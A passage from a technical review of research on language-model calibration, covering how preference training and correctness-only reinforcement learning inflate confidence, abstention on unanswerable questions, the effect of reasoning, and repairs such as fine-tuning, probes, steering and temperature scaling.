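A version for DPO did improve discrimination. It continues training a DPO model on its original objective and adds pairs that teach the model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. AUROC rose in all 24 comparisons with the starting DPO model (two models, six question sets, with and without reasoning). Mistral-7B improved the most on GSM8K with reasoning, where its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19. Llama3-8B's AUROC also rose on that test, but its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 52.8%. This method trains the language model itself to state suitable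 confidence, so its success supports the view that developers must train self-knowledge on purpose.

### How preference training sharpens probabilities

Even an unbiased reward model can leave a language model overconfident. RLHF looks for probabilities $\pi$ that earn a high average reward without straying too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

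The last term is the *KL divergence*, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's replies, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective. It becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

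Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the first answer's reward is higher by $2\beta$. The odds in favour of the first answer start at 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies them by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which makes them about 11 to 1. The model's probability for that answer rises to about 92%, although the answer is no more likely to be true than before. If the reward had favoured the second answer by the same amount, that answer's probability would have risen from 40% to about 83%.

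This sharpening can leave discrimination intact. If the reward gap were always $2\beta$ in favour of the leading answer, a 60% answer would become 92% and a 90% answer would become 98.5%, so their order would be preserved. A correction after training could then recover much of the lost calibration, which fits Kadavath and colleagues' success with a single temperature adjustment. But if the gap depends on tone or style and varies from question to question, a doubtful answer can end up with higher confidence than a well-founded one, and adjusting the overall level of confidence will not restore the order.

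The usual values of $\beta$ make the effect extreme. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the same solution in terms of people's preferences. If a share $p$ of raters prefer the first of two replies, the standard model of preferences makes the best solution proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

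Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises preference odds to the 10th power or higher. If 80% of raters prefer one of two replies that start out equally likely, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best solution gives the preferred reply a probability of 99.9999%. Real training usually stops well short of the best solution, so the formula shows the direction of the pressure better than its size.

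In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, DPO left a Mistral-7B model worse calibrated on MMLU and TruthfulQA than it had been after SFT. They then trained the same starting model with a different objective. The KL penalty does two jobs, since it keeps replies close to those of the starting model and also keeps them varied. Slocum and colleagues split it into two terms, with a weight $\beta$ for closeness and a weight $\alpha$ for variety. The best solution becomes

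$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta$ this is ordinary RLHF or DPO. With $\alpha = 2\beta$, the 92% answer above would end at 77%. Raising $\alpha$ brought the calibration error below that of the SFT model that training started from, while accuracy stayed close to that of the DPO model. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on the probability of a whole reply, whereas the ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, and raising it soon produces nonsense in longer text.

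### Repairing calibration by training on questions

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that more training on knowledge reduced the calibration damage attributed to preference training. Their results are the strongest evidence against a general claim that training for capability harms calibration.

Xiao and colleagues blame the initial overconfidence on *preference collapse*. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a model favours the preferred reply more strongly than people do. If 70% of raters prefer reply A, the model may choose it 99% of the time. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

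To repair the damage, they trained four preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA. They tried two methods. *Calibration-aware fine-tuning* (CFT) is ordinary supervised training on the correct letter. The reported version has no separate calibration term because adding one made little difference. *Regularized CFT* (RCFT) also trains the model to predict the text of the question, and adds a loss term that moves the model's confidence toward its accuracy on answers with similar confidence.

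| Model | Accuracy: before / CFT / RCFT | ECE: before | ECE: temperature scaling | ECE: CFT | ECE: RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 62.3% / 64.1% / 83.4% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4% / 44.8% / 60.2% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 62.1% / 66.1% / 85.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% / 65.1% / 83.0% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

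CFT cut ECE by 65% to 88%, while accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points, far too little to explain the drop in ECE. Both improvements carried over to ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, where OLMo-2's ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.023 and its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.9%. GPT-4 judged the CFT models' replies to be about as good as the originals overall, so CFT also largely preserved the benefits of preference training.

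#### The accuracy threshold

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when such a repair is possible. They define a threshold, $A^*$, as the highest accuracy a model can have with zero calibration error. A model below this threshold is in the *calibratable regime* and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it is the *non-calibratable regime*, where, by definition, some calibration error must remain.

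Xiao and colleagues also prove that the ECE of a model with accuracy $A$ need not exceed $2\,|A^* - A|$. If the threshold $A^*$ is 60%, a model that is 50% accurate could have an ECE anywhere from 0 to 0.2. A model that is 70% accurate could also have an ECE of 0.2 or less, but never 0. They conclude that preference-tuned models usually lie below the threshold, because CFT repaired their calibration without reducing accuracy, and that RCFT pushes them above it.

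The theory is hard to test because nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model. The bound also assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Such a model could give every correct answer a probability of 100%, making it perfectly accurate and calibrated, so the threshold would be 100% and the second regime would disappear. The threshold is useful only if real models are limited in the probabilities they can represent, and the theory doesn't specify those limits.

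#### Knowledge or confidence?

Xiao and colleagues present domain knowledge as the cure for overconfidence, but they write in their appendix that CFT teaches "patterns rather than knowledge", including patterns that affect confidence. They say the version that also trains the model to predict the question does teach knowledge, but it leaves the model overconfident unless they add the calibration term.

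In the version without the calibration term, Llama's accuracy rose to 89.6% and its ECE fell to 0.088, less than half its starting value. But an overconfident model that gets 10.4% of its answers wrong can have an ECE of at most 0.104, so Llama must have been almost fully confident in nearly all its answers. Its calibration had improved because it made fewer mistakes, and its confidence had not become more informative. OLMo-2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

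Adding the calibration term at the chosen strength left ECE almost unchanged in those three models and lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. At nearly twice that strength, accuracy fell to between 39% and 49% across the four models. With only the calibration term, the models guessed at random and were almost perfectly calibrated.

The jump in accuracy also seems specific to the training datasets. The RCFT models were 15 to 19 points more accurate than the CFT models on questions from those datasets, but did no better overall on ARC-Challenge.

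CFT therefore provides the cleaner evidence. The preference-tuned models got more than a third of such questions wrong, often with high confidence. CFT probably worked by correcting these confident mistakes, as training on unknown facts did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The effect of training seems to depend on whether the loss is a proper scoring rule and whether the training questions expose the model's mistakes.

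Xiao and colleagues chose models that were already badly calibrated and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent, so their results can't show how common the problem is. They also say Vicuna-7B was trained with RLHF, but the only training they describe is fine-tuning on 125,000 shared conversations. If that description is complete, preference collapse can't explain Vicuna's overconfidence, although CFT still fixed it.

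The CFT results don't include AUROC, so CFT may have corrected the models' level of confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* gives some reason to expect better discrimination too. Its supervised run cut Qwen3-4B's average ECE across seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. However, the training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so part of the improvement probably came from training confidence directly.

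## Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers

RLVR removes one source of overconfidence, because the program that checks a final answer gives no credit for a confident tone. But the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can't teach the model how sure to be of any particular answer, as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*.

### A training run on mathematics

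A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It then makes every token in the better-than-average responses more probable and every token in the others less probable. The size of the push is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in eight is right, it gets a push of +2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

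In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, with its long "thinking" mode off. The model's average token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so nearly every answer had the same high confidence.

They tested the model on five sets of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Besides ECE, they report a *positive calibration error* (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

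| Average over five question sets | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Token probability: PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Token probability: ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Token probability: AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence: PCE | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Stated confidence: ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Stated confidence: AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues emphasize the rise in PCE for token probabilities, from 0.312 to 0.362. This rise is hard to interpret because, by their formula, PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't exceed ECE, but after training it did. They may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by all answers. In that case, the model's overconfidence got worse in the bins where it occurred, while its calibration error over all answers fell. The reported confidence of 0.98 must come from different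 answers or a different calculation than the reported ECE, since with an accuracy of 60% it would make ECE at least 0.38.

The AUROC scores are easier to interpret. After training, token probabilities were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on four of the five question sets, and stated confidence was worse on all five. Some of this decline could be because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. (The five separate scores before training average 0.776, not the 0.796 that Ma and colleagues report, but this doesn't alter the direction of the change.)

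### Why the reward pushes toward certainty

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the form of the reward. On a given question, the expected reward is the total probability of all the correct responses:

$$J = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y).$$

The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so a model can always maximize it by putting all its probability on one correct response. Ma and colleagues conclude that training leads to exactly that unless an entropy term rewards variety. Their proof shows only that this collapse is one way to earn the full reward. They acknowledge in their appendix that any spread over correct responses does equally well, so a model with five correct solutions could give each a probability of 20%. A KL penalty would also help preserve the spread, because the best solution under it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the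 same factor, but this run had no such penalty.

Besides, a model that is certain of a correct answer isn't overconfident. The trouble starts when it can't tell which answer is correct. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model has no way to distinguish the cases. If it chooses A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

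The best choice is $q = 1$, which earns 0.6, whereas choosing A 60% of the time earns only 0.52. Under the logarithmic loss of pretraining, the best choice would be $q = 0.6$. Rewarding only correctness makes the model put 100% on an answer that is right 60% of the time. It would also put 100% on an answer that is right 90% of the time, so its probabilities would no longer show which answer is more reliable. This could explain both the fall in AUROC and the rise in confidence.

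Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence spreads to new questions because a small change in a question can change the right answer while barely changing the model's probabilities. GRPO itself probably adds to the effect. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) attributes part of the overconfidence to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can move a probability. In GRPO, this limit tends to favour increases. Another cause is that every token in a successful response gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. The result was high confidence in both right and wrong outputs.

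### Stated confidence after RLVR

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *CALIBER*, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. They first trained both models to write their reasoning, answer and confidence in a fixed format, then rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems with numerical solutions (BigMathDigits). They also tested the models on TriviaQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

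| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BigMathDigits | 76.1% → 78.9% | 0.208 → 0.211 | 0.64 → 0.50 |
| 30B, BigMathDigits | 75.1% → 83.3% | 0.137 → 0.162 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| 7B, GPQA | 35.7% → 38.6% | 0.419 → 0.609 | 0.58 → 0.50 |
| 30B, GPQA | 54.0% → 59.9% | 0.248 → 0.400 | 0.63 → 0.50 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 62.9% → 64.5% | 0.276 → 0.317 | 0.76 → 0.67 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 52.6% → 57.4% | 0.298 → 0.418 | 0.60 → 0.51 |

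Accuracy rose and AUROC fell in every row. In five of the six rows, the final ECE almost equals the share of wrong answers, which again suggests that the models were nearly fully confident in all their answers. On a fourth set, SimpleQA, both models got only about 5% right. ECE rose there too, but the 7B model's AUROC improved slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63.

It isn't obvious why this training inflates stated confidence. A confidence number written after the answer can't affect whether the answer is right, so on average the reward should push that number neither up nor down. The inflation probably comes from side effects, such as GRPO's bias toward raising probabilities or a more assertive style of reasoning before the number, but Finlay and colleagues didn't test the cause. The models' stated confidence may also have varied little before training. Fan and colleagues found that it clustered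 on a few values even in a base model without GRPO training, and GRPO did not spread it out.

### Why guessing pays

Scoring only for correctness rewards a model for guessing instead of saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam in which a blank scores the same as a wrong answer. If a student's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and a blank earns none, so guessing is the better choice whenever $p$ is above zero.

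They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit. RLVR applies the same scoring during training. In the GRPO example, an honest "I don't know" among the eight responses would get an advantage of −0.38, the same as a wrong answer, while a lucky guess would get +2.65.

Kalai and colleagues trace the underlying errors to pretraining. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. They prove a rough lower bound on the resulting errors. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but developers choose models by benchmark scores that penalize declining.

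Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline.

The incentive argument concerns whether a model should answer and has little bearing on how confident it should sound. Under ordinary grading, a model that guesses loses no points for adding that it has only a 20% chance of being right.

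### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should have declined to answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about something nobody knows, and others leave out necessary information. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in problems from GSM8K. A small language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgements matched human labels 88% of the time.

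AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B. When a question called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had targeted. s1.1 became more accurate on the answerable versions of these problems, but on the unanswerable ones it often invented the missing information and gave an answer based on it.

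Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLVR, because both reasoning models learned by supervised training on reasoning that other models had written. The direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. SFT and DPO mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context, and RLVR then reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

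Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but did not improve abstention on the GSM8K problems, and worsened it on another set of unanswerable mathematics problems. Yet the written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. Instructions describing when to abstain also made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without many more needless refusals. Both findings fit the view that models have some of the relevant knowledge but report it badly. Kirichenko and colleagues, however, regard the instructions as a practical aid that doesn't fix how models reason about uncertainty.

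### The evidence that reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues make a strong case for the opposite view. Their count of 33 wins in 36 comparisons probably includes one model's results twice, since their main tables show identical scores for QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode on all six question sets. Without one of the two, the count is still 27 wins in 30.

They also tested whether the reasoning itself was responsible. They cut off each model's reasoning after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each point. They used factual questions, where accuracy changed little as the reasoning went on. With more reasoning, the reasoning models became steadily better calibrated and their AUROC rose. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse.

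The table shows three other tests on TriviaQA. The first compared Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off and on. In the second, Yoon and colleagues showed an ordinary model three examples of slow reasoning before asking the question. In the third, they had GPT-4.1 edit a reasoning model's text to remove detours and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the answer.

| Change | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
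|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B: thinking off → on | 71.7% → 74.2% | 0.169 → 0.079 | 0.67 → 0.78 |
| GLM-4-32B: ordinary prompt → slow-reasoning examples | 78.3% → 80.0% | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: detours removed → full reasoning | 73.1% → 72.7% | 0.161 → 0.042 | 0.73 → 0.78 |

The slow-reasoning examples improved ECE and AUROC in all three ordinary models on both sets of factual questions. Accuracy again changed little in most of these tests. Considering other answers seems to give the model evidence about its own answer. Discussing its confidence helped much less, and forcing it to continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably help.

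On TriviaQA, removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened calibration (ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.109) but improved discrimination (AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.84). The model now used almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%, and was usually right at 95% and usually wrong at 65%.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate the effect of reasoning before an answer from the effect of training on a correctness reward. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode doesn't change its weights, so comparing the model with the mode on and off shows the effect of reasoning. Ma and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues compared models before and after training, which shows the effect of the reward. A model may gain useful evidence by reasoning and still learn to report full confidence every time.

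It also matters whether confidence is measured before or after the model answers. Finlay and colleagues distinguish the chance that a model will solve a question, given only the question, from the chance that a particular answer is right, given the question, the reasoning and the answer. Yoon and colleagues measured the second. Ma and colleagues did too when they asked for stated confidence, but its AUROC still fell during training. So under a correctness-only reward, a model's confidence can get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones even when it is measured after the model has answered.

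The wording of the confidence request explains some of the difference in calibration. Yoon and colleagues normally told the model to assess its reasoning and then choose one of ten described levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Ma and colleagues asked for only a number. When Yoon and colleagues did the same, much of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE disappeared. On one set of factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.380, about the same as the ordinary model's 0.374. However, the reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, so their advantage in discrimination doesn't depend on the scale.

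The reasoning model's advantage was less consistent on multiple-choice questions, where the ordinary GLM-4 had a higher AUROC than its reasoning counterpart on both mathematics sets. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage. The ordinary model lowered its confidence from 95% to 85% when its own answer wasn't among the options. The missing answer was useful evidence of a mistake, but a model answering an open-ended question wouldn't have that evidence.

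All the questions in Yoon and colleagues' tests have an answer, so a model can become less sure of its own answer by finding another plausible one. Unanswerable questions are harder in a different way, because if a problem lacks a necessary number and the model invents one, checking the arithmetic will only confirm the solution based on that number.

The by-product view of self-knowledge is therefore partly right. Long reasoning improves discrimination, even in models not trained to report confidence honestly. But discrimination got worse in the experiments that isolate the correctness reward, including in Finlay and colleagues' models, which also wrote out their reasoning before answering.

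### Predicting success before an attempt

When failure has serious consequences, a model needs to judge before starting a task whether it can do it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before making its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

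More capable models were mostly no better at this. Only the Claude family showed a trend, in which more capable models were less overconfident and appeared to have a higher AUROC. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

In the second experiment, a model was offered nine tasks in a row and chose whether to accept each one. It earned $1 for each accepted task it solved and lost $1 for each it failed. It could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After a few offers, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of them and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it must have been making better use of its existing ability to tell which tasks it could solve. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates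 of success, but those estimates were too high.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems from SWE-Bench Verified and could use tools, such as running code, up to 70 times per problem. After each use, Barkan and colleagues asked the model to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the predictions to improve as the models became familiar with the problem, but only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first step.

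The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on problems they went on to fail. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, which limits how far Yoon and colleagues' findings apply. Reconsidering a factual answer can turn up a rival answer, but a long programming task can produce many signs of progress without showing whether the final code will pass the tests.

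OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in these experiments, and the upward trend in the Claude family may have continued. In the medical comparison, GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-4.1-nano at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the models in that test rated their confidence in answers to exam questions, which is probably easier than judging the outcome of work they have yet to do.

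## Confidence inside the model and confidence in its words

A model that claims 95% confidence in every answer may still have internal activity that better indicates which answers are wrong. If so, developers could correct its stated confidence without teaching it anything new. Miao and Ungar defend this view with evidence from *linear probes*, which are simple formulas for reading information from a model's internal activity.

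As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a vector $\mathbf{h}$ of several thousand numbers, called its activations. A linear probe predicts some property from them:

$$\hat y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b.$$

To fit a probe for accuracy, a researcher records the activations for many questions, notes how often the model answers each one correctly, and chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that best predict this accuracy from the activations. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe also predicts accuracy on new questions, the activations contain information about accuracy, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction in which accuracy varies.

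### Two unrelated directions

Miao and Ungar fitted two probes to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. For the accuracy probe, they gave the model problems to solve, without mentioning confidence, and measured its accuracy over 50 attempts at each. For the confidence probe, they asked the model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, not to solve it. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

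The two directions had a *cosine similarity* below 0.04 in every layer. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the probes' directions were hardly more alike than random ones. Erasing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its predictive power. The model therefore made little use of the information about its accuracy when it stated its confidence.

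The relationship between confidence and accuracy changed when Miao and Ungar asked for both a rating and a solution in one prompt. They computed one direction from the difference between high- and low-confidence activations, and another from the difference between high- and low-accuracy activations. The cosine similarity of the two directions reached +0.26 when they asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when they asked for both, so activity associated with high confidence was also associated with low accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is doubtful because they asked for the rating first and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that confidence improves when a model states it after reasoning.

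### Steering the stated confidence

To test whether the confidence direction controls what the model writes, Miao and Ungar changed the activations directly. They asked for ratings under 11 sets of instructions, from extremely cautious to self-assured, and subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ratings. This gave a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$, which they added while the model wrote its rating:

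$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

On the MATH problem set, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with $\alpha = -0.75$ and 99% with $\alpha = 0.75$.

Their fix combines the two tools. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving a problem, using only the activations at the end of the question. If the estimate is 30%, the method looks up the value of $\alpha$ that produced an average rating of 30% on validation questions, then uses that value to steer the model's rating. The solution comes from a separate run without steering, so accuracy doesn't change. The table shows the results on MATH. The average error is the mean gap between confidence and accuracy on each question.

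| Model | ECE: stated | ECE: steered | Average error: stated | Average error: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

These large improvements show less about self-knowledge than they seem to. The steered rating repeats the probe's estimate, so a developer could get the same information by printing that estimate. Miao and Ungar also used labelled validation questions to calibrate the probe and averaged 50 steered ratings per question. The models probably got most of the problems wrong, since their token probabilities had an ECE of about 0.7. A model that gave the same suitably low rating every time would also have an ECE near zero, and Miao and Ungar don't report AUROC.

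The experiments also don't show that post-training makes stated confidence unreliable. The models in the table appear to be base models, and their stated confidence was already poor. Steering vectors from base models worked on the instruction-tuned versions, for example lowering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average confidence from 88% to 11%. So the direction that controls stated confidence survives post-training, at least in part. Miao and Ungar didn't test whether the accuracy direction survives too, which matters more for the claim that post-training leaves self-knowledge intact.

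### Whose answer it is

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this on six open instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers put the same answer to an MMLU question in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

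Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" refers to the average for phrases. Individual models varied widely, with a gap for phrases of 3 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 46 in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

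This suggests a simple fix: present the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. On MMLU, this lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. They think a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. *Sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have the opposite effect, because it would make the user's answers seem more credible.

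Part of the improvement comes from the design of the test. It covered all four options of each question, so three quarters of the "own" answers were wrong, and most were not the model's choice. Lowering confidence on every answer will improve calibration on such a set. However, the repair also lowered average ECE by 0.08 to 0.14 on GSM8K, which has no answer options.

The evidence is mixed on whether the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In plots of the results, confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, whether the answers were attributed to the user or to the model. But one cluster of wrong answers got confidence near zero when attributed to the user and up to 60% when attributed to the model. The model could apparently recognise these answers as wrong, but didn't when they seemed to be its own.

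### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Base models tend to have well-calibrated token probabilities, so *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to correct post-trained models. The method sets a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. This requires a set of questions but no correct answers.

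Matching the two models on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose the base model gives option A 60% and option B 40%, while the post-trained model gives B 95%. Changing the temperature can't make the post-trained model rank A above B, so the closest match is 50% for each, which requires an infinite temperature. A few such questions push the fitted temperature far too high. The base model's 40% also doesn't reliably indicate the post-trained model's accuracy, because the post-trained model may have learned something that changed its answer. Luo and colleagues therefore fitted the temperature only to questions on which both models chose the same answer.

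This lowered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct's ECE on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.097 from ordinary temperature scaling with a small labelled set. The two models don't have to be related. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-3-12B to lower GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070.

They also tested a series of Llama-3.1-8B models that the research institute Ai2 had released after successive stages of post-training.

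| Last stage of training | ECE before correction | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 |

Calibration got much worse between SFT and DPO, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison, but RLVR hardly changed it. Adjusting a single temperature for each model removed most of the calibration error at every stage, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF-trained models.

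However, a single temperature can do little to improve discrimination. Luo and colleagues found that the corrected model was more accurate among answers above any given confidence threshold. This can happen even if confidence ranks the answers no better than before, because lowering confidence leaves fewer answers above a fixed threshold.

### A record of past mistakes

Prompting can also change a model's confidence without changing its weights. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model first plays 50 rounds of a game with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In each round it gives an answer and a confidence $c$, then receives a score. With four options, the scores are

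$$30\log_2(4c) \;\text{ if right}, \qquad 30\log_2\!\left(\tfrac{4(1-c)}{3}\right) \;\text{ if wrong}.$$

A confidence of 25%, which is appropriate for a pure guess, scores zero whether the answer is correct or wrong. At 90%, the model gains 55 points for a correct answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. Before each new question, the prompt includes the full record, a note on whether the model has been overconfident, and an instruction to think step by step.

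Across four models and three question sets, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the drop came from the instruction to reason.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

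Reasoning lowered ECE partly by making the answers more accurate. Under the full method, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13% to 82%, so its high confidence was much more often justified. Adding the game record to the reasoning prompt lowered ECE a little further but also lowered AUROC. The full method left AUROC below its starting value for o3-mini (0.684, down from 0.720) and gpt-oss-20B (0.701, down from 0.721).

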